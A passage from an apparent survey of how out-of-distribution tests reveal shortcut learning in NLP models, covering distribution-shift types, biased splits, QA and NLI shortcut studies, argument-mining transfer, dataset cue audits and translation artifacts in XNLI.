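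An average over a shifted test set can also hide a failure on part of it. If a cue works 99% of the time on half of the set and 70% on the other half, its overall rate of 84.5% is enough to put the shortcut model ahead. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups of items like the weaker half. They found groups, sometimes making up more than half of the test set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Such a search will always turn up a few items by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for groups this large whose items have related content.

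Miller and colleagues had already found an exception to the line. On microscope images of breast-cancer tissue, models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from another hospital. The hospitals used different stains and imaging methods. Some models may have relied on these differences more than others, but the experiment did not establish that.

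### Kinds of shift

The word "shift" covers several changes. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on language models and classified 619 experiments along five axes: the motive for the test, the type of generalisation (such as to new domains or languages), the statistical kind of shift, its source, and the stages of training and testing between which it occurs.

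The statistical part starts from the identity p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is a text and y its correct label. The main categories are:

- Covariate shift: the mix of texts changes, but the right label for any given text stays the same. HANS is an example.
- Label shift: the same text has a different right label. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.
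- Full shift: both change, as when researchers adapt a translation system to new pairs of languages.
- Assumed shift: researchers take it for granted that the test data differ from the training data, without checking.

These categories do not determine whether a shortcut will fail. In a covariate shift, the correct label for each text stays the same, but a cue's reliability depends on the mix of texts, so it can fall to 90% or to 10%.

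The source of the shift is more helpful, because it determines how much researchers control. They can take two corpora that differ naturally, split one corpus along some dimension, generate a test set for a model trained on natural text, or generate both the training and the test data. Changing the domain or the language usually means comparing natural corpora, so what happens to the cue is left to chance. Researchers who generate a test set, such as HANS, can decide what happens to it.

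Training methods that handle one kind of shift may not handle another. *OoD Bench* (2022) identified two kinds in widely used datasets and sorted benchmarks by which kind dominated. Methods that were strong on one group had limitations on the other, so success on several benchmarks from the same group is weak evidence of success on the other group.

### Out of which distribution?

Researchers who trained BERT on MultiNLI could say fairly precisely what counted as in-distribution for that task. A set of legal questions or Swahili news stories may be new to a model trained on trillions of words from the web, or it may resemble millions of documents in the training data. Outsiders can't check which is true if the developer keeps the data secret.

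Hupkes and colleagues classify many tests of large models as "assumed shift" because the difference between the training and test data has not been verified. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by many contributors, includes some meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models tested on it were not public. Developers who had the training data often published no thorough analysis of how it related to their tests. Models also learn from general text first and from examples of particular tasks later, so a test can differ greatly from the task examples but still resemble the general text.

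In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured the distance between sets of real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They trained 81 small models on prompts from particular periods, groups of users or places, and tested them on prompts from other periods, groups or places. One of their measures, MAUVE, falls towards 0 as two sets of texts become less alike. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and only 0.05 between prompts from different places.

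They then used GPT-4o to judge each model's answers against those of a model trained on prompts from the new setting. The original models lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the users came from a different group. These losses under a measured shift are large, but they are not evidence of shortcuts, because a model that used no shortcuts would also lose to one trained on the right kind of prompt.

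Plain sentences like those in HANS can break a cue with very little change, while a test very far from the training data can leave a cue intact. Distance from the training data is therefore not quite the right way to judge whether a test can expose a shortcut.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tried to allow for changes that nobody has measured. A standard way to predict performance on unlabelled new data is to give more weight to the old items that resemble it. This corrects only for differences that are visible in a model's numerical representation of the text. It misses facts about who wrote or labelled the text, as well as details that the representation loses. Lin and colleagues bounded the resulting error:

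error of the estimate ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ measures how poorly the visible variables predict the model's loss (its error), and ν measures how much the two sources differ in those variables. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables help explain the loss, C_D measures how much they help distinguish the two sources, and ρ measures how closely these two roles are connected.

The bound is zero if C_Y or C_D is zero. This makes sense because a hidden cue distorts the estimate only if the model's errors depend on it and it differs between the sources. The data do not determine ρ, C_Y or C_D, so researchers have to choose plausible values, for example by hiding a known variable and seeing how much difference it makes.

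Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, using a set of competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of the set. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both versions, but more so where the alterations changed the logic of the problems.

### Splitting one dataset in a biased way

An easier way to create a shift is to divide a single dataset unevenly, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared such splits with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks. Their "adversarial" split used an algorithm to make the test items as different as possible from the training items. For the new samples, they chose text that users would expect a decent system to handle, such as articles from another news source or tweets from the following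 day.

The table gives some of their results as the percentage of a simple baseline's errors that the system eliminated.

| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Identifying which word a sentence contains | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
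| Classifying news headlines | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

On four of the seven tasks, the new sample was harder than the adversarial split. The largest gap was in detecting swapped words, where the training sentences and the new ones came from different collections of books. Rearranging one pool of data can change how often its features occur, but it can't add anything that the pool lacks. If every sentence in a pool went through the same processing, the effects will be present in every split.

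The choice of split also changed which system looked better. On a random split, the part-of-speech tagger scored 96.2 with its final component and 95.2 without it. On the new sample it scored 92.7 with the component and 93.0 without it, a small but statistically significant reversal like the one in the worked example.

Søgaard and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should ideally have several independent test sets, and that biased splits are the next best thing. Their evidence supports using these tests to predict performance, though the systems were small by today's standards. It doesn't establish that the drops came from shortcuts, since they found that changes in language use over time had a significant effect.

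### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A model can learn a shortcut that works in every subject area it has seen. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied one in which the grammatical pattern of a question reveals its subject, and the subject helps the model guess the answer. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

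In a controlled experiment, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For countries, a typical wording was that X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. All the wordings were equally vague, so their meaning didn't show whether a fact was about, say, a country or a musical genre. The researchers then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern taken from another type of fact. They also replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same class, or rephrased the sentence completely.

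| Wording | 1B model, usual pattern | 1B model, borrowed pattern | 13B model, usual pattern | 13B model, borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

(Percentage of correct answers; 1B and 13B stand for 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

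The borrowed pattern roughly halved accuracy, although the requested fact was the same and the wording was equally neutral. The drop was no smaller for the larger model. Within the usual pattern, substituting antonyms made almost no difference, which suggests that the models made little use of what the sentence claimed. But substituting random words reduced accuracy sharply, so these models did not rely on the sequence of word classes alone, contrary to what the Paris example suggests.

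Testing several wordings helps separate explanations that a single drop in performance could not distinguish. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would do well with every wording in both patterns. One that understood the prompts would do well with synonyms and paraphrases in either pattern, and badly with antonyms and random words.

An ordinary out-of-domain test would probably miss this shortcut. People use different sentence patterns to ask about food than to ask about geography. A model that had learned which patterns go with each subject could score well on both, and adding a third subject from its training data would not expose the shortcut. It shows up only when someone puts a question about one subject into the pattern of another.

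Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the prompt, OLMo-2 7B fell from 85% on its "in-domain" prompts to 48% on the others, and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, stayed at 33%. These results are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment that models can learn such pairings. The researchers counted a prompt pattern as in-domain for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it had not. A pattern that led to a wrong answer for any reason would tend to do so again after a change of synonyms, so some of the drop follows from the definition. The controlled experiment does not have this problem. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not confirm what data GPT-4o and Llama 4 were trained on, and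 that they tested no reasoning models.

### Whether adversarial tests measure the ability

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected to collecting items that current models get wrong, which seems a natural approach if informative tests are those in which a cue misleads. They argued that this practice guarantees low scores but obscures the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

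Bowman and Dahl mainly criticized adversarial filtering, in which the makers of a benchmark keep only items that some reference model gets wrong. Suppose the reference model is right on 90% of items in general and a rival on 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. On the filtered items, the reference model scores 0% and the rival 80%, so the worse model wins because it makes different mistakes. They noted that any imperfect model can be made to look bad with a benchmark made entirely of its own errors. They warned that this encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". Filtering also removes whole skills from the test if the reference model has already mastered them, even though a later model might lack them.

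They preferred to repair ordinary in-distribution benchmarks. They asked for valid coverage of the task, reliable labels, enough items to detect real differences, and measures that discourage social bias. To improve validity, they suggested having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data or linguists work with the crowd workers as they write. Hupkes and colleagues instead wanted tests on shifted data to be standard practice.

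The objection is right about filtered sets used to rank models, but it applies much less to HANS. McCoy and colleagues chose its items to test a stated rule, not because a particular model had failed on them. Bowman and Dahl accepted that expert-written sets can help diagnose specific failures, but objected to using them as broad measures of progress. They also saw a place for adversarial competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid items that fool each one, which avoids singling out one model.

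Their own standard of validity also seems to require some testing on shifted data. They wrote that any clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain. The obvious way to check this is with another test from a different source. A single in-distribution benchmark can't check it, however many items it has.

Targeted sets also need fewer items to diagnose a shortcut. Bowman and Dahl calculated that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Similarly, if a cue is right 99% of the time, an ordinary test needs 10,000 items to include about 100 on which the cue misleads, while a targeted set needs only those 100. However, a score on those 100 items does not estimate how often the model is right in ordinary use.

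## Whether different datasets reward the same shortcuts

Premise 2 requires that datasets for the same task differ in their regularities. This seems likely, since they often come from different people, websites and years, but the same shortcut can still work despite all of those differences. Extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by picking out a stretch of a passage, is a good place to check because researchers have documented an unusually large number of shortcuts there.

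### Ranking the same models twice

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied ten models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and the researchers trained the other five themselves. They ranked the models once by their scores on other datasets and once by how much they relied on shortcuts. If tests on other datasets expose shortcuts, the two rankings should agree.

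Five tests used data that differed from the training data. TriviaQA matches trivia questions with web pages, NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and SearchQA uses text retrieved by a search engine. Natural Questions uses questions that people typed into Google. AdversarialQA has questions that annotators wrote to fool a model trained on SQuAD.

The shortcuts were five that earlier researchers had found in question-answering models:

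- Question-word distance: pick an answer close to words from the question.
- Keyword match: pick an answer that shares rare words with the question.
- Shared words: assume that the answer contains some words from the question.
- Entity match: pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned if the question begins with "who".
- Answer length: expect an answer of a certain length.

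To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions on which it works and questions on which it doesn't, and compared a model's accuracy on the two parts:

reliance = (accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it doesn't) / accuracy where it works

A model that scores 90% on one part and 81% on the other has a reliance of 10%. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Think Twice*, but used the plain difference between the scores instead of the ratio. For question-word distance, they counted the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word, then looked for the cut-off that gave the largest gap in accuracy. To avoid counting chance differences, they scored 100 random samples of 800 questions from each part. After leaving out the most extreme samples, they reported the gap between the highest score on the worse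 part and the lowest score on the better part.

The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models agreed with their ranking by average reliance. Kendall's τ is the difference between the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a small correction for ties. Ten models make 45 pairs. The pair counts are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers trained a model on each dataset.

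| Test | τ | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Reliance of a model trained on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 | 3.22 |
| Average of the tests | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | |

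TriviaQA scores predicted reliance on shortcuts slightly better than SQuAD scores did, while Natural Questions scores barely predicted it. DeBERTa-Large came first on TriviaQA but eighth on Natural Questions. A developer who chose the top model on Natural Questions or NewsQA would get T5-Large, with an average reliance of 4.65%. ELECTRA-Large, which tied for first on SQuAD, had an average reliance of only 3.61%, so SQuAD, the in-distribution test, would have been the safer choice here.

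With only ten models, small differences in τ mean little. TriviaQA's τ is higher than SQuAD's only because about three more pairs of models are ranked in the same order. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so SearchQA and Natural Questions may have no relationship to shortcut reliance. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the values above 0.7.

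The paper also gives two values for TriviaQA, 0.81 in a figure and 0.87 in a table, and two for AdversarialQA, 0.76 and 0.78. The appendix scores give the lower value in both cases. They also suggest that the average of 0.76 includes SQuAD, because the average without it is 0.72. Averaging all five shifted tests was therefore hardly better than using SQuAD alone, and worse than using TriviaQA alone.

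Even a high τ doesn't prove that a test detects shortcuts. Stronger models tend to score higher on every dataset and to lose less where a shortcut fails, which is probably why SQuAD itself reaches 0.70. The study is also limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters, nearly all built to pick out a stretch of text. It covers only known shortcuts, so Natural Questions might be good at exposing one that nobody has described yet.

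### Datasets that teach the same shortcuts

To find out whether these shortcuts were peculiar to SQuAD, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a bigger and improved version of BERT, on each of the other datasets and measured its reliance on the shortcuts, again using SQuAD's questions. Every model had learned some of them. The models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied on them slightly less than the SQuAD-trained model did, and the one trained on Natural Questions relied on them about as much. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD-trained model where the shortcuts failed. A shortcut that a model learns from TriviaQA and that works on SQuAD presumably works on TriviaQA too, so a SQuAD-trained model that uses it can gain accuracy there.

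The factor of five may exaggerate the difference. For a model trained on trivia and web pages, SQuAD is an out-of-domain test, and a loss of eight points is a larger share of a score of 50% than of a score of 90%. Some questions are also harder whether or not a model uses shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues checked this by measuring the same gaps in the answers of SQuAD's human annotators, and found a considerable gap only for answer length. Answer length is also the shortcut with the largest measured reliance in all ten SQuAD-trained models, so part of the average reliance probably reflects ordinary difficulty.

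Mikula and colleagues had already seen the same overlap between datasets, and they also found that scores on shifted tests can rise while reliance on a shortcut grows. They trained BERT with a method that lowers a model's confidence on questions that a shortcut can answer. When they applied it to question-word distance, the model gained 7.5 points on Natural Questions and an average of 2.8 over three shifted tests, but its reliance on that shortcut increased by 1.1 points. Another method reduced reliance the most but lowered scores on shifted tests by an average of 5.3 points. Judging the two methods by shifted tests alone would therefore favor the one that was worse at reducing reliance on shortcuts.

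*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compares three shortcuts by how many bits a model needs to learn a dataset where each shortcut works, much as Yogatama and colleagues measured codelength. Of the three, using the answer's position in the passage was the easiest to learn on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

TriviaQA is among the worst datasets to train on and among the best to test with. Both can be true because a dataset can reward a shortcut and still rank the better readers first. A shortcut that answers 40% of the questions correctly is worth learning, but a better reader can still easily beat it. Štefánik and colleagues found that dataset size, passage length and format did not explain the training results, but they suspect that format affects the test results. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections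 and those of Natural Questions contain references, so a score on either dataset may largely reflect how well a model handles these features.

### Transfer between inference datasets

The NLI datasets appear more consistent, although some of them share a source. Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, trained 72 models on SNLI and tested them on SNLI and nine other sets. The models ranked similarly on every pair of sets, with rank correlations of at least 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations were highest, often above 0.95, between sets derived from SNLI, and lower between sets from different sources. Testing on ten sets from one source is therefore a much weaker check than testing on ten from separate sources.

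But these models ranged from about 78% to 93% on SNLI, and such differences in quality would produce high correlations whatever the models had learned. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this effect. They tuned OPT and OLMo 2, two families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on SNLI or MultiNLI. At many points during training they tested each model on its own dataset and on seven others. They used the in-distribution score to predict each shifted score, then correlated the prediction errors:

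e = actual shifted score − score predicted from the in-distribution score

ρ = correlation between e on one shifted test and e on another

If two tests reward the same shortcut, a model that has picked up more of it than usual should do unexpectedly well on both, so the correlation ρ should be positive. A shared ability would also make ρ positive. The correlations showed no stable pattern. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations.

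This mildly supports premise 2, since one shortcut that worked on all the tests should have produced a more consistent pattern. But noise could have hidden such a pattern, because the researchers tuned each model on at most 128 examples and repeated runs sometimes gave very different results. They also could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in earlier training.

The individual scores vary widely with the choice of test. After tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 58.8% on HANS, where chance is 50%. MultiNLI shares some of SNLI's cues, such as "never" in contradictions, and a researcher who used no other out-of-domain test would have seen a successful transfer.

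### Seventeen datasets of arguments

In argument mining, a model predicts whether a sentence is or contains an argument. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" is an argument, while "Should governments spend more money on improving roads and highways?" is not. Ideally, a model would recognise an argument by its structure, whatever its topic.

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this on 17 English datasets, including medical abstracts, student essays, presidential debates and tweets. They took 1,700 sentences from each, half of them arguments. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and WRAP, a model with extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17. They measured macro F1, which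 gives arguments and non-arguments equal weight; random guessing scores about 0.5.

The best models averaged 0.79 on the datasets they had trained on. On other datasets, 97% of the results were below that figure, 62% below 0.65, and 8% below 0.5. In this case, changing the dataset revealed a drop that the usual benchmark scores had not shown.

Feger and colleagues then used leave-one-dataset-out testing. They trained a model on 16 of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had had its turn:

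score for dataset i = result on dataset i of a model trained on all the datasets except i

A model trained this way can't profit from a cue that exists only in the dataset left out. The precaution can matter a great deal: Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that detectors of malicious prompts scored 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. (The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.)

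The method can't detect a cue that works in all 17 datasets, because a model trained on any 16 of them will learn the cue and use it to score higher on the remaining one.

As a further check, Feger and colleagues removed function words, punctuation and linking expressions such as "because". This deletes about half of each sentence and leaves mostly words about its topic. The first example above becomes "increase routes people transport easily". The table gives the best result of the four models on six of the datasets.

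| Dataset | Trained on this dataset | Same, with function words removed | Trained on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC (online debates) | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| CE (Wikipedia) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| AFS (online debates) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| IAM (mixed sources) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FINARG (company earnings calls) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

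AFS covers only three topics, and its models did almost as well without the words that link the parts of an argument. Training on AFS helped little on other datasets, and vice versa. AEC models, by contrast, can rely on such words because the dataset's labels come from five markers ("so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that"). A model that finds these markers gets nearly everything right, but its accuracy falls when they are deleted.

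Training on 16 datasets helped somewhat. The four models averaged 0.63 to 0.66 on the dataset left out, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 after training on a single dataset. Feger and colleagues concluded that joint training reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the models also had 16 times as many sentences to learn from, which might explain the gain by itself. WRAP did best overall, but its largest advantage was on TACO, a set of tweets. Two of the researchers had created both WRAP and TACO.

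Besides shortcuts, differences in how the datasets define an argument could explain the drops. Most of the datasets label claims, but some of these count any stance as a claim and others count only a conclusion. A model could learn one definition perfectly and still fail a test that uses another. Feger and colleagues acknowledged this, and the results partly support it. Two of the three largest losses in leave-one-dataset-out testing were on AEC and AFS, whose definitions no other dataset uses. But the loss on UKP, which also has its own definition, was only 0.09. Relabelling a sample from each dataset under one set of guidelines would help separate the two explanations.

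### Why the two cases differ

The size of the drop does not distinguish question answering from argument mining. The ten SQuAD-trained models averaged 86% on SQuAD and 43% on TriviaQA, counting only answers that matched the key exactly. Several of their shortcuts also work on the other datasets, but only the direct measurements showed this. The drop alone would suggest that these models, like those in argument mining, had "learned the dataset".

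A more plausible difference is the source of the cues. In question answering, they come largely from the form of the task, because anyone who writes a question about a passage is likely to reuse some of the words near the answer, whatever the topic. In argument mining, many of the cues came from the subject matter. The 17 datasets were very similar in sentence structure, but any two shared only 7% to 36% of their vocabulary. A model that associates "abortion" with arguments can't use that cue in a computer graphics paper.

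If this is right, testing on a new subject area should expose cues tied to a topic, but cues that come from the task format or the instructions to annotators will often still work. The "never" cue in SNLI and MultiNLI fits this pattern, though the pattern is generalised from a few tasks. Feger and colleagues also did not look for particular cues that all 17 datasets might share, so they could have missed some shortcuts that work across them. After training on one dataset, RoBERTa averaged 0.57 over all the test sets with or without the function words, so the little it carried over was probably not the structure of arguments.

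### Work on large generative models

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-ranking comparison on the large generative models of 2026. The closest older evidence, from Mikula and colleagues' tests of two generative models trained on many tasks, is mixed. Flan-T5 relied on shortcuts almost as little as human annotators did, but its training had included SQuAD. Shortcuts affected T0, which had not been trained on SQuAD, even more than they affected the models trained only on SQuAD.

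In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) combined 33 argumentation datasets into a benchmark and tested five families of large language models on 46 tasks. They examined how worked examples, reasoning steps and model size affect the results. The results show how widely the models succeed but don't identify the cues they use.

*BenchMarker* comes closer for multiple-choice questions. Its three models answer from the options alone and also guess the missing question, and another model checks whether the guess is right. A correct guess suggests that the model inferred the question, so the toolkit flags a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

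Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so these shortcuts evidently don't determine which model scores highest. The models may still use them, because the ranking would also stay the same if all ten benefited equally.

### Choosing datasets by their cues

Researchers can check datasets for known cues before using them, rather than hope that the datasets differ. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied the same simple classifier to 14 benchmarks. The classifier works without the question, using six features of the answer text that cover negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Its AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests the detection of made-up answers, 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.641 on MultiNLI and 0.591 on SNLI. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it was 0.509,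 which is close to chance.

HaluEval QA is easy for the classifier mainly because its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and the classifier scores 0.971 on those items. Because of this overlap, good results on both benchmarks would look like stronger evidence of an ability than they are.

A high AUC on two datasets doesn't prove they share a shortcut, however, because the classifier is trained separately on each. For example, long answers might usually be false in one dataset and true in the other. A better check would be to train the classifier on one dataset and apply it unchanged to the other. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean the same rule works on both, and one near 0.5 would mean the rule does no better than chance on the second. If the AUC were well below 0.5, the rule would tend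 to give wrong answers on the second dataset, which would make that dataset a good test for models trained on the first.

If no suitable dataset exists, researchers can prune an existing one. Namjoo and colleagues score each pair of answers by how strongly it follows the dataset's overall pattern, remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the AUC falls to a chosen limit. Then they put back any pairs that don't push the AUC over the limit. This reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Gururangan and colleagues described how deleting the easy items can turn a cue into a sign of the opposite label. Retraining after each removal guards against this, but only for the six features, and a model may use others.

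A cue's presence in a dataset also doesn't mean that models use it. On TruthfulQA, negation is the classifier's most useful feature, but a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception. Rejecting TriviaQA because models can learn shortcuts from it would have meant losing the test that best matched the ranking by reliance. Auditing the text can narrow the choice of datasets, but checking whether a test exposes a shortcut requires models with a measured reliance on that shortcut.

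## What a change of language rules out

Translating a test replaces every word in it, which few other changes of dataset do. A model that treats the string "never" as a sign of contradiction can't do so on a Swahili test, where the string doesn't occur. But most of the shortcuts described so far don't depend on English spelling, and translation leaves them largely intact.

| Shortcut | What it relies on | After translation |
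|---|---|---|
| The string "never" signals contradiction | English spelling | Gone |
| Any negation signals contradiction | Meaning | Still works |
| A long hypothesis is neutral | Length | Still works |
| Shared words signal entailment | Relation between the two sentences | Works less well if translators handle the sentences separately |
| The answer is near words from the question | Relation between question and passage | Still works |
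| One option is implausible whatever the question | Content of the options | Still works |

A good Swahili score rules out the first rule in the table but not the second.

Shortcuts that survive translation limit how much evidence extra languages provide. Suppose a model that uses a shortcut has an 80% chance of using one that survives translation. Then q is 0.8 in the argument about shared shortcuts, and the cap of 1/q means that passing in any number of languages can multiply the odds in favour of ability by at most 1.25.

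### One set of items in fifteen languages

A parallel benchmark has the same items in every language. The best known is XNLI, with 7,500 items in each of 15 languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. To make it, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 250 new sentences from each of ten text sources used for MultiNLI. Workers from the MultiNLI pool wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each sentence, and four other workers checked each label. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately, so that the premise would not influence the translation of the hypothesis. The researchers copied the labels from the English version.

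The copied labels mostly remained correct. Two bilingual annotators relabelled samples of 100 items and agreed with the original label on 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones. The researchers did find a Chinese item whose label no longer held. "Upright" follows from "standing", but it had been translated as "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing".

Conneau and colleagues translated the hypotheses instead of asking people to write new ones in each language, partly to keep the data as similar as possible across languages. That makes scores in different languages easier to compare, but premise 2 of the argument from many tests requires tests with different regularities. In all 15 languages, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest signs of contradiction. The researchers expected such cues and accepted them as unavoidable.

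Larger parallel benchmarks carry more shortcuts into more languages. For *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate 12 datasets, covering 61 languages in all. These include SNLI, MultiNLI, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which all have known shortcuts in English. Passing the MultiNLI part in all 61 languages is therefore much closer to passing one test than 61 separate tests.

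### What translation changes by accident

Translation also alters some cues unintentionally. If both sentences of an English item contain "children", one translator may write "niños" and another "chicos", so the Spanish sentences share fewer words than the English ones. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed that such differences had a large effect on the models of the time.

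XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa trained on text in 100 languages, was tuned only on English examples, as is usual with XNLI, and then tested in the other languages. Each label applies to a third of the items. XLM-R answered "entailment" on 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in other languages. A model that relies on word overlap would choose "entailment" too rarely in this way when the overlap shrinks.

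Next, they machine-translated the English training data into Finnish and back into English, again translating premise and hypothesis separately. XLM-R's average on XNLI rose from 81.0% to 83.2%, although it had seen no new items or additional languages. To test whether the gain was limited to translated text, they had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new items. The altered training data made no clear difference on these items (81.0% before and 80.8% after), but it raised the score on professional English translations of them from 77.5% to 78.8%.

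A set of English stress tests suggests what had changed. Two check whether a model understands antonyms and numbers, and two add misleading word overlap or negation.

| Training data for XLM-R | Antonyms | Numbers | Misleading overlap | Misleading negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 61.2 |
| English, via Finnish | 60.6 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 64.6 |
| Finnish | 64.3 | 50.3 | 77.8 | 68.5 |

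Training on translated text made XLM-R less dependent on overlap and negation but much worse at antonyms, so a model that relies less on a shortcut does not necessarily understand text better.

Artetxe and colleagues concluded that XLM-R worked better across languages than its XNLI scores suggested, because part of the gap between English and the other languages came from translation. But part of that gap also reflects the model's use of word overlap as a shortcut. They acknowledged that the artifact could be said to lie in the English originals, with translation merely weakening it. They recommended that benchmark makers write original items in each language, or at least translate whole documents at once. Translating whole documents would make languages easier to compare, but it would also preserve more of the overlap cue in all of them.

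*Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports results on a Chinese version of HANS, which is designed to break the cue. XLM-R, tuned on English, scored 77.6% on the lexical-overlap items, about the same as the best model tuned on Chinese (75.4%). On the subsequence items, it scored 48.8%, compared with 61.5% for the Chinese-tuned model. People scored 98% on the whole set. English training evidently had not taught XLM-R to handle these sentences in Chinese, and an ordinary translated test would have included few of them.

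### Two languages in one item

XNLI has the same items in every language it covers, so a researcher can pair an Arabic premise with a Spanish hypothesis and keep the original label. Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, used this method to remove nearly all the word overlap between the two parts of each item. They tested three older models: mBERT (a multilingual BERT), a small version of XLM-R, and InfoXLM, which was also trained on sentences paired with their translations. They fine-tuned all three on English data for three tasks. Each cell gives the average score with both parts of the item in one language, then the average with the parts in two languages.

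| Task | mBERT | XLM-R | InfoXLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 65.7 → 54.5 | 74.2 → 64.8 | 75.4 → 70.3 |
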